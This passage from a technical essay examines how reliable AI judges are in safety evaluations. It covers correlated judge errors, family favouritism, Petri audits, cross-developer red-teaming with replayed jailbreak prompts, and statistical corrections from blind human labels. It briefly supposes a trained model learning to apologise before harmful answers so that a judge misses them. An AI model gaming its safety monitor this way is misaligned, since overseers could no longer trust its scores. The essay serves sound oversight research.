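Since company names are a poor guide, a developer could measure similarity directly. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa but bases the expected agreement on the models' accuracies:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

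Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer to a question, averaged over all questions. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the models assign to each option and adds up the results. This treats a model that is 51% sure differently from one that is 99% sure. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. If the accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and every question has *m* options, then

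expected agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*m* − 1).

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers questions where both happen to choose the same wrong option. Strictly, *a* is the average probability that a model gives to the right option. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two judges are each right on 90% of safe-or-unsafe labels. If their errors were independent, their expected agreement would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 94% of labels, CAPA is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.67. In every 100 items, each judge makes ten mistakes, seven of them on the same items as the other judge. With two labels, equal accuracies and plain verdicts instead of probabilities, CAPA equals the error correlation *r* in Kohli's formula.

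Goel's team used the measure to test whether judges favour similar models. They gave 39 models 8,707 academic questions, once as multiple choice and once with free-text answers. They calculated accuracy and similarity from the multiple-choice results. Nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

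All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Part of this was deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After the team adjusted for multiple-choice accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. That measure is an imperfect guide to the quality of free-text answers, so the remaining correlation may partly reflect real differences in quality. Shared errors could explain this result, as they could explain why GPT-5 passed its own failing code. The result also means that excluding a judge's own family from a ranking doesn't make the ranking fair to the remaining models.

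The same measure can help in choosing a labeller. Goel's team trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the improvement was −0.85, which weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy.

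More accurate models, however, made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for chance. The team found this by sorting 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with those from other developers in its group. Kim and colleagues also found on HELM that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. As with the résumé ratings, errors in the answer key could account for some of this. If the trend is real, replacing every judge on a panel with a newer, more accurate model would reduce the number of mistakes, but the judges would share more of those that remained.

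### A different kind of judge

Language models may err together because they all work in the same way. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared them with decision models, which assign a probability to each permitted answer and write no text. They tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They used 5,003 judgments from seven public benchmarks, covering essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and health advice.

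The researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets (84 errors per model) and looked at the three language models' outputs for the same items.

| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeat its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected rates are high because they allow for judges that share a bias, such as marking everything too harshly. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. Combining the judges in a jury never clearly improved on the most accurate single judge.

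Some of these "errors" may be reasonable opinions. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges may also have lacked information that the raters had. On most of the datasets, all the judges read the same rewritten criteria, while the human raters had worked from each benchmark's original instructions. If the criteria did not state a convention about when to award top marks, every judge would err in the same direction. A panel that grades safety data from one short summary of a policy has the same weakness, even if its models come from different developers.

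The two designs are also partly connected. The Decider is a Qwen model with further training, and its training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a sibling of one of the three language-model judges, to label synthetic examples. Perplexity's documentation doesn't give the number of these examples. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data.

### Several developers' models in Petri

Anthropic's Petri is an open-source tool for testing how models behave in long conversations. As Anthropic described it at its release in October 2025, a researcher writes "seed instructions", such as a request to test whether a model will deceive its user. An auditor model turns these into a scenario, plays the user and simulates any software tools. A judge model then scores the conversation on traits such as deception, and people can read the conversations with the most worrying scores. These readers can catch false alarms,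 but they will rarely see a harmful conversation that the judge scored as harmless.

In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each ran all 181 seed instructions on every model under test, producing 362 conversations per tested model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every conversation, giving 1,086 scores per tested model. *CAREBench* also used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

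If the three judges count equally, a bias in one of them shifts the average by only a third as much. Using two auditors similarly reduces the influence of how either one asks questions. But every judge scores the same list of traits, and every conversation starts from the same seed instructions, so adding judges can't reveal a behaviour that no seed instruction tries to provoke.

The seeds may also work better on some models than others. Anthropic advises seed writers to try drafts on several models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet that misbehave more readily. A scenario that provokes an old Claude model is more likely to be kept, and it may be less effective at exposing the weaknesses of a Gemini or Grok model.

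Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results. Each comes from a developer that also supplied an auditor and a judge, and Opus 4.5 was itself one of the judges. The reported scores are averages, so they can't show whether the Claude judge was more lenient toward Claude than the other two judges were. Every judge scored every conversation, so researchers could use the underlying data to make the column-wise comparison that Awuni and colleagues recommend. They could also repeat it for each auditor to see whether a model behaves better when the auditor is a related model.

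### A second grader for political bias

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used another developer's model only to check the grades. The test had 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had treated the two sides equally, and Anthropic regraded a sample with Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

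| Comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether a pair was even-handed | 94% | 92% |
| Correlation of models' even-handedness scores | over 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Correlation of models' scores for mentioning opposing views | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Correlation of models' refusal scores | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The sibling and GPT-5 have similar agreement rates, but all three correlations are clearly lower for GPT-5. The agreement rates are inflated because most answers were even-handed. If each grader had passed 90% of pairs, roughly the average score in the main test, they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Agreement rates of 92% and 94% would then correspond to kappas of 0.56 and 0.67. The correlations are also uncertain, because the main test covered only six models, so one unusual result could change them considerably.

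Anthropic points out that human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar test. That is evidence of reliability, not validity.

The graders' disagreements were the most useful part of the check. In an appendix on a sample of 250 prompts, Anthropic reports that the two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but avoided the request, for instance by saying only that the issue was complex. It also passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was noticeably better argued. Claude failed both kinds. Llama 4's low score of 66% in the main test therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader interprets "even-handed", and a third model's vote wouldn't settle which interpretation is right.

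Some of the agreement came from adjusting one grader to fit the other. Claude's grades were probabilities, while GPT-5 gave plain answers. Anthropic says in its code repository that it lowered Claude's cut-off for "mentions opposing views" from 0.5 to 0.1 to match GPT-5 more closely. This change makes the two sets of scores easier to compare but weakens them as independent evidence on that measure.

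GPT-5 also used Anthropic's prompts and grading instructions. Anthropic trains Claude toward its own idea of even-handedness, so comparing Claude's grades with those from another developer's model can show whether Claude applied the instructions unusually, but not whether the instructions describe political fairness well.

### Exchanging whole tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. When OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it supplied the scenarios and prompts as well as the grading. A gap in Anthropic's list of harms, or a blind spot in a Claude judge, would therefore not automatically carry over into OpenAI's tests.

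A test from another developer isn't necessarily neutral, however. In one test, OpenAI used a set of conversations meant to make models disobey their standing instructions. People had found these prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI replayed them unchanged to Claude. Both Claude models did better than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI says it expected this because the attacks were aimed at its own models. The Claude models may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. A fairer comparison would give people equal time to attack each model.

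OpenAI's automatic grader was also wrong often enough to change a comparison, even though it came from outside the Claude family. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models performed on a par with o3 once OpenAI took the grader's mistakes into account. OpenAI doesn't attribute the mistakes to a preference for its own models, and a grader that had seen only OpenAI models' answers could easily misread another developer's style of refusal.

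VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models more resistant to jailbreaks than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. Agreement between two separately written sets of tests is stronger evidence than agreement between three judges reading the same conversations, because the tests don't share prompts or grading instructions. But OpenAI's detailed results were less uniform, and in one jailbreak scenario the Claude models resisted better with reasoning switched off.

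The exchange also helped cover harms that a developer's own tests leave out. Anthropic tested for whistleblowing and what it called "bizarre behavior", and OpenAI wrote that tests in such specialised areas showed how its models behaved beyond the subjects it prioritised internally.

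## Human adjudication and correction of judge scores

Comparing verdicts from different developers' judges can reveal disagreement, but not which verdict is right. Adjudication means settling an item's label by a procedure separate from the one that first produced it. Usually, people label a sample, and a statistical method uses their labels to correct the judge's score on everything else. The evidence in this section comes from experiments on human annotators, statistical theory and audits, mostly on subjects other than safety. The worked examples use invented numbers unless they name a source.

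### A design for blind adjudication

Suppose several models have each written 10,000 replies, and a judge has marked every reply safe or unsafe. A developer could check the judge in five steps:

1. Sort the replies by the model that wrote them and by the judge's verdict, then draw a random sample from each group.
2. Remove the model's name, the label the item was meant to have and the judge's verdict, and shuffle the items together.
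3. Have at least two people label each item without discussing it.
4. Settle their disagreements by a rule written before labelling starts.
5. Allow the answer "harmful, but not covered by the taxonomy".

The rows for human checking have to be drawn at random because files are often in some order. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports an audit that took the first rows of each file. One file was sorted by category, so its human check covered only one category and missed those that mattered most in the results.

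Sampling flagged and unflagged replies separately ensures that people see enough unsafe ones, but the results then need weighting. Suppose that in every 1,000 replies the judge flags 120, of which 76 are unsafe, and misses another 51 unsafe replies among the 880 it passes. If people label 100 replies from each group, they will find about 63 unsafe replies among the flagged ones and 6 among the rest. The judge seems to have caught 63 out of 69, or 91%. But each unflagged reply in the sample represents about seven times as many replies as a flagged one. With the right weights, the judge caught 76 out of 127, or 60%. The weighted result depends heavily on those six replies, so if the aim is a precise overall unsafe rate, nearly four-fifths of the human labels should go to unflagged replies.

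*MisleadQA* (2026) used six annotators, none of whom had helped build the test, to check 150 items. Each item went to two annotators, and every possible pair shared exactly ten items, so an annotator who read the instructions differently from the others would stand out.

For the written rule, a third person can cast the deciding vote, but the developer should keep the original votes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with a person whose label was held back. In the studies with better human agreement, the models' agreement with that person averaged about 0.89 on texts where two other people agreed and 0.66 where those two disagreed. Some of a judge's apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings of texts that people also disagree about.

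The fifth step keeps harmful replies that the taxonomy doesn't cover from being counted as safe. If people mark 100 of 800 replies unsafe and another 12 harmful but not covered, the developer can report an unsafe rate of 12.5% under its policy and 14% with the uncovered harms included.

### Why people should check items on which the models agree

Human labels are expensive, so many teams use them to settle disagreements between model labellers. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about audio, used two model labellers and sent the items they disagreed on to two human annotators, with a third if needed. Where the models agreed, people checked only a sample. The paper calls model agreement a reliable signal because two people checking that sample agreed with each other on over 95% of error positions. However, it would be more useful to know how often they agreed with the models.

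*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 records where the best models disagreed with the human labels, and found that the annotators had made many of the mistakes. It acknowledges that annotators and models could also both be wrong, but assumes that such cases are very rare or don't exist.

*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) found that shared errors weren't rare in the pipeline it examined. Four open models read passages from 15,600 company filings and marked whether each filing stated a numerical limit imposed by a lender, such as a maximum debt ratio. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI then read 420 of the filings in full. The four original models had all answered "no" for 220 of these, but the Anthropic and OpenAI models found a limit in 16 of the 220. After weighting, about 5% of the unanimous "no" answers were wrong, and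 all four models had missed an estimated one in eight of the filings that stated a limit.

All 16 errors came from rules that the four models shared, such as which passages they saw and which clauses the prompt asked for. Reviewing only the cases where the models disagreed would have found none of them. The true error rate could be higher or lower, since the readers were also language models, but the finding is still a concern for anyone whose labellers all work from one harm taxonomy and one prompt. When Gun changed one shared rule, each model flagged about 3 percentage points more filings, while disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points.

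Medical researchers call retesting only the disputed cases discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect reference, reports that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. Some researchers have proposed retesting a sample of the agreed cases as well, but according to the review it is still unclear whether that removes enough of the bias. A properly weighted random sample would remove the bias if the people checking it got the labels right.

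Checking only disagreements is sound only for comparing two student guard models. When both give the same verdict on an item, both are right or both are wrong, so the item adds nothing to the difference in their accuracy. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* applies this idea to an updated medical model and its predecessor. Experts adjudicated only 307 of 4,302 episodes. The method estimated the new model's specificity at 87.5%, close to the 88.9% from a separate validation, though with a wider interval. The method needs outside information to turn the difference into an absolute accuracy, which a developer needs to decide whether a model is safe enough.

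Agreement between models can also help people find mistakes in an answer key. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models answered the 1,500 questions of MMStar, a benchmark with images. On 134 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and the key had a different one. Those questions are a good place to start a human review, but they aren't proven errors, because when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time.

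### What happens when people see the model's label

Hiding the model's verdict takes some effort, so it can seem reasonable to have people review a suggested label instead. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this practice in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main task, annotators assigned themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism", to 200 quotations from conversations about Covid vaccines. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B.

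| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1 against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its higher F1 came entirely from the change in the answer key. Llama's F1 rose by a similar amount, from 0.44 to 0.79, when annotators saw Llama's suggestions. The increase in overlap also occurred when the screen said the suggestions came from AI.

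Having five people review every item didn't solve the problem. The suggestions even made the labels look more reliable. The five annotators unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance. A developer who saw only the second figure might think the task had become clearer.

The experiment can't show how many of the extra labels were wrong. Annotators working alone agreed with each other only modestly, and with so many themes to consider, they may have missed some that the suggestions correctly included. But even helpful suggestions remove the independence that an audit needs. The themes were also more open to interpretation than many safety labels, and the annotators were crowdworkers, so trained safety reviewers might be less influenced by the suggestions.

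People also accept wrong suggestions on factual tasks. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors. A safety review form that requires a written reason only when the reviewer overrules the model could discourage corrections in the same way.

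Some teams say plainly what an unblinded review can establish. The human reviewer for *HOLogicBench* (2026), a logic benchmark, could see the model's annotations and chose the same status for 54 of 64 outputs. The paper reports this as agreement with the annotations, not as a measure of their accuracy. It adds that the sample deliberately included many errors, so it can't be used to estimate how common errors are.

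### Correcting the judge's unsafe rate

Once people have labelled a sample blind, the developer can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, meaning its accuracy on unsafe and on safe replies. The judge's flags are a mixture of unsafe replies it caught and safe replies it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

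true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models and adds confidence intervals.

Suppose a judge flags 12% of a model's replies and has a specificity of 0.95. The developer has pooled human labels from many models and found a sensitivity of 0.80. The formula gives 0.07 / 0.75, an estimate that about 9.3% of the replies are unsafe. But if this model is related to the judge, and the judge catches only 60% of its unsafe replies, the formula gives 0.07 / 0.55, or about 12.7%.

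| Per 1,000 replies | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Really unsafe | 93 | 127 |
| Unsafe and flagged | 75 | 76 |
| Safe but flagged | 45 | 44 |
| Total flagged | 120 | 120 |

The judge's output is the same in both columns, so nothing in its score tells the developer which one applies.

The difference can decide whether a model passes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's observed rate. If the developer allows at most 10% unsafe replies, the observed rate may reach 12.5% with the pooled sensitivity, but only 10.5% with the related model's own sensitivity. A model with 12% of its replies flagged would pass under the first limit and fail under the second.

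### Calibrating for each generator

A pooled sensitivity can hide large differences between models. For example, the 0.80 could come from five models with equal numbers of unsafe replies, where the judge caught 85% of them for four models and 60% for the model related to it. If the judge flags 12% of the replies from each, all five get the same score, but the true unsafe rate is about 8.8% for the unrelated models and 12.7% for the related one.

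Fiedler found differences of this kind in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. A useful summary of a judge's quality is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction formula. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose grades carry no information. The Mistral judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

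Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the Mistral judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this false gap to 33 points. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates gave an estimated gap close to zero, with a 95% interval from −64 to +53 points. That interval is too wide to help choose a model, but it shows that the judge is too inaccurate for this comparison.

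The Gemma judge also did worse on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, by almost the same margin as the Mistral judge. Being from the same model family therefore can't be the main cause here, and a developer who recalibrated only for related models would have missed the problem with the Mistral judge. A judge's accuracy can also vary between kinds of output from one model, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of the correction that handles each kind separately.

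High overall agreement with people doesn't by itself justify skipping this step. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge with 95% agreement could score one model 5 points too high and another 5 points too low. Without further information, it could reverse any true difference smaller than 10 points.

Training can also invalidate an old calibration, for instance if a student learns to apologise before a harmful answer. The developer would then need fresh human labels for the new version.

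### Uncertainty from a small human sample

The sensitivity of 0.60 is itself an estimate. Suppose it comes from 100 replies that people confirmed as unsafe, of which the judge flagged 60. If everything else were known exactly, the standard error of the corrected rate would be approximately

true rate × √[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / 100] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

which is 0.127 × 0.049 / 0.55, or 1.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about 10.5% to 15%, so it excludes the pooled estimate of 9.3%.

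The specificity is also uncertain, and this matters more here because most replies are safe, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects many of them. If the 0.95 came from only 100 confirmed safe replies, the interval would widen to between 6% and 20%. For this judge, the variance formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues implies that people should label about three safe replies for every unsafe one.

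With 12.7% of replies unsafe, people would have to label about 790 random replies to find 100 unsafe ones. Those labels alone give an estimate of the unsafe rate with a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points. Using them to correct the judge gives a margin of 3.4 points, even if the judge grades millions of replies, so the developer would do better to use only the human labels.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when this kind of correction beats human labels alone. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, their condition requires both to exceed about 85% if half the replies are unsafe, roughly 92% at the unsafe rate in this example, and 98% if only 2% of replies are unsafe. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of people's preferences between replies, was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. The correction is more attractive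 when a developer can reuse old calibration labels, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed.

### Prediction-powered inference and its limit

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human labels with many judge verdicts. It measures the judge's average error on a random human-labelled sample and subtracts that error from the judge's overall rate:

estimate = judge's rate on all replies + (people's rate − judge's rate on the sample).

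If people mark 12.25% of the sample unsafe and the judge flags 11.25% of it, the correction is 12.25% − 11.25% = 1%. If the judge flags 12% of all replies, the corrected estimate is 12% + 1% = 13%. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone, which avoids the problem in the previous example.

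Dorner and colleagues calculated a limit on how much human labeling such methods can save. Let ρ be the correlation between people's verdicts and the judge's on individual replies. However many replies the judge grades, the estimate is at most as precise as one based on 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels without the judge. For the related judge above, ρ is about 0.56 and the factor is 1.47. At best, the 790 labels would give the precision of about 1,160, and the margin of error would shrink from 2.3 points to 1.9.

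Under their main theorem, the factor can't exceed two if the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's score, which on a safety test is the share of safe replies. For a model that is safe 98% of the time, the limit therefore applies when the judge agrees with people on 50% to 98% of replies. Agreement alone doesn't guarantee any saving, since a judge that called every reply safe would agree with people 98% of the time and contribute nothing.

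The theorem assumes safe-or-unsafe scores, a random sample labelled by people, and a method that gives unbiased estimates without modelling the prompts. A more accurate judge can save more human labelling. If it makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit rises from two to four. In the related example, the judge agrees with people on 90.5% of replies and the model is safe on 87.3%, so the limit of two doesn't strictly apply, but the saving is still below two because the correlation is weak.

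Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on academic questions and chatbot comparisons. The savings factor stayed below two except when the strongest models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Sampling within separate groups, as in the adjudication design above, rarely raised the factor above two. Newer judges may correlate better with people, but the models under test have also improved, and the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it judges.

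### Validation without human labels

Some developers have no labelled safety data for their language or sector. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose three checks for such cases and apply them to SimpleAudit, their tool for comparing models. As in Petri, an auditor model questions the model under test and a judge grades the conversation. The validation used eight Norwegian scenarios.

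The team first checked whether scores respond to a known difference by comparing ordinary Qwen3.5 models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. With a reasonably capable auditor and judge, a random run of the ordinary model had at least an 89% chance of scoring higher than a random run of its altered copy at every model size.

The second check is whether the scores depend mainly on the model under test. That model accounted for about 52% of the variation left after allowing for the auditor and judge. The corresponding figures were 28% for the auditor and 25% for the judge. (These shares can add up to more than 100% because each has a different denominator.)

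For the third check, the team repeated the runs. A safe model's score from a single run typically differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Averaging nine runs reduced the gap to 0.9 points.

A tool that fails these checks isn't fit for comparing models. Passing them is weaker evidence, as Gautam and colleagues acknowledge, because it doesn't establish that the score reflects safety in real use. A judge that only rewarded apologies could pass the first check, since removing refusals also removes most apologies. A judge that made the same mistake consistently would pass the third.

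The checks as the team ran them also can't detect whether a judge favors models from its own family, because the tested models, auditors and judges in the main validation were all Qwen3.5 models. If the judge gave every Qwen model ten extra points, the safe and altered versions would remain just as far apart, and repeated runs would be just as stable. The error would appear only when someone compared a Qwen model with another developer's. The recommended default of using one model as both auditor and judge also makes it harder to tell whether a strange score came from the questions or the grading.

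The team compared its local judges with GPT-5. Of the cases GPT-5 rated severe, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or acceptable, while the two larger judges did so for about 10%. This comparison is a sensible way to reject a poor judge, but no human checked GPT-5's own verdicts.

### A small crossed experiment

Testing every combination of generator, labeller and judge from three model families requires nine students and 27 grades. A smaller version uses one model from developer A and one from developer B, each serving as generator, labeller and judge. Both models reply to the same prompts and both label all the replies, which gives four labelled datasets. The developer running the experiment trains one student on the replies marked safe in each dataset, always starting from the same base model, which comes from a third developer. Both judges then grade all four students on new prompts,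 and people label a random sample of the students' replies blind.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Is a labeller lenient toward its own family's text? | The gap between the two labellers' unsafe rates on generator A's replies, against the same gap on generator B's |
| Does a judge favour students of its family's generator? | The gap between the two judges on generator A's students, against the same gap on generator B's |
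| Does a judge favour students of its family's labeller? | The same gap between judges, with the students grouped by labeller |
| Do both judges make the same errors? | Both judges' verdicts against people's on the human sample |
| Which data made the students safer? | People's unsafe rates for the students |

Suppose the results, averaged over the two labellers, look like this:

| Students trained on replies by | Unsafe according to judge A | Unsafe according to judge B | Unsafe according to people |
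|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| Generator B | 11% | 9% | 14% |

The unsafe rate under judge A is 4 points lower than under judge B for generator A's students, and 2 points higher for generator B's. The students' real safety can't explain this 6-point swing because both judges scored the same replies, and a judge's general strictness can't explain it because each judge scored both groups of students. If the two judges are equally biased, each lowers the unsafe rate of its own family's students by 3 points relative to the other family's.

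This comparison needs no human labels, so it can use every reply the judges graded. But it can't distinguish favouritism from a blind spot that a student has learned and its related judge shares, and it can't detect unsafe replies that both judges miss. The judges' average is 10% unsafe replies for each group of students, while people find 15% and 14%. Replacing one judge with the other, or averaging them, would leave most of that gap.

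With 200 human labels per student, the overall human rate of 14.5% would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is enough to show that the judges' 10% is too low. Each student's rate would have a margin of about 5 points, so ranking the students would take many more labels.
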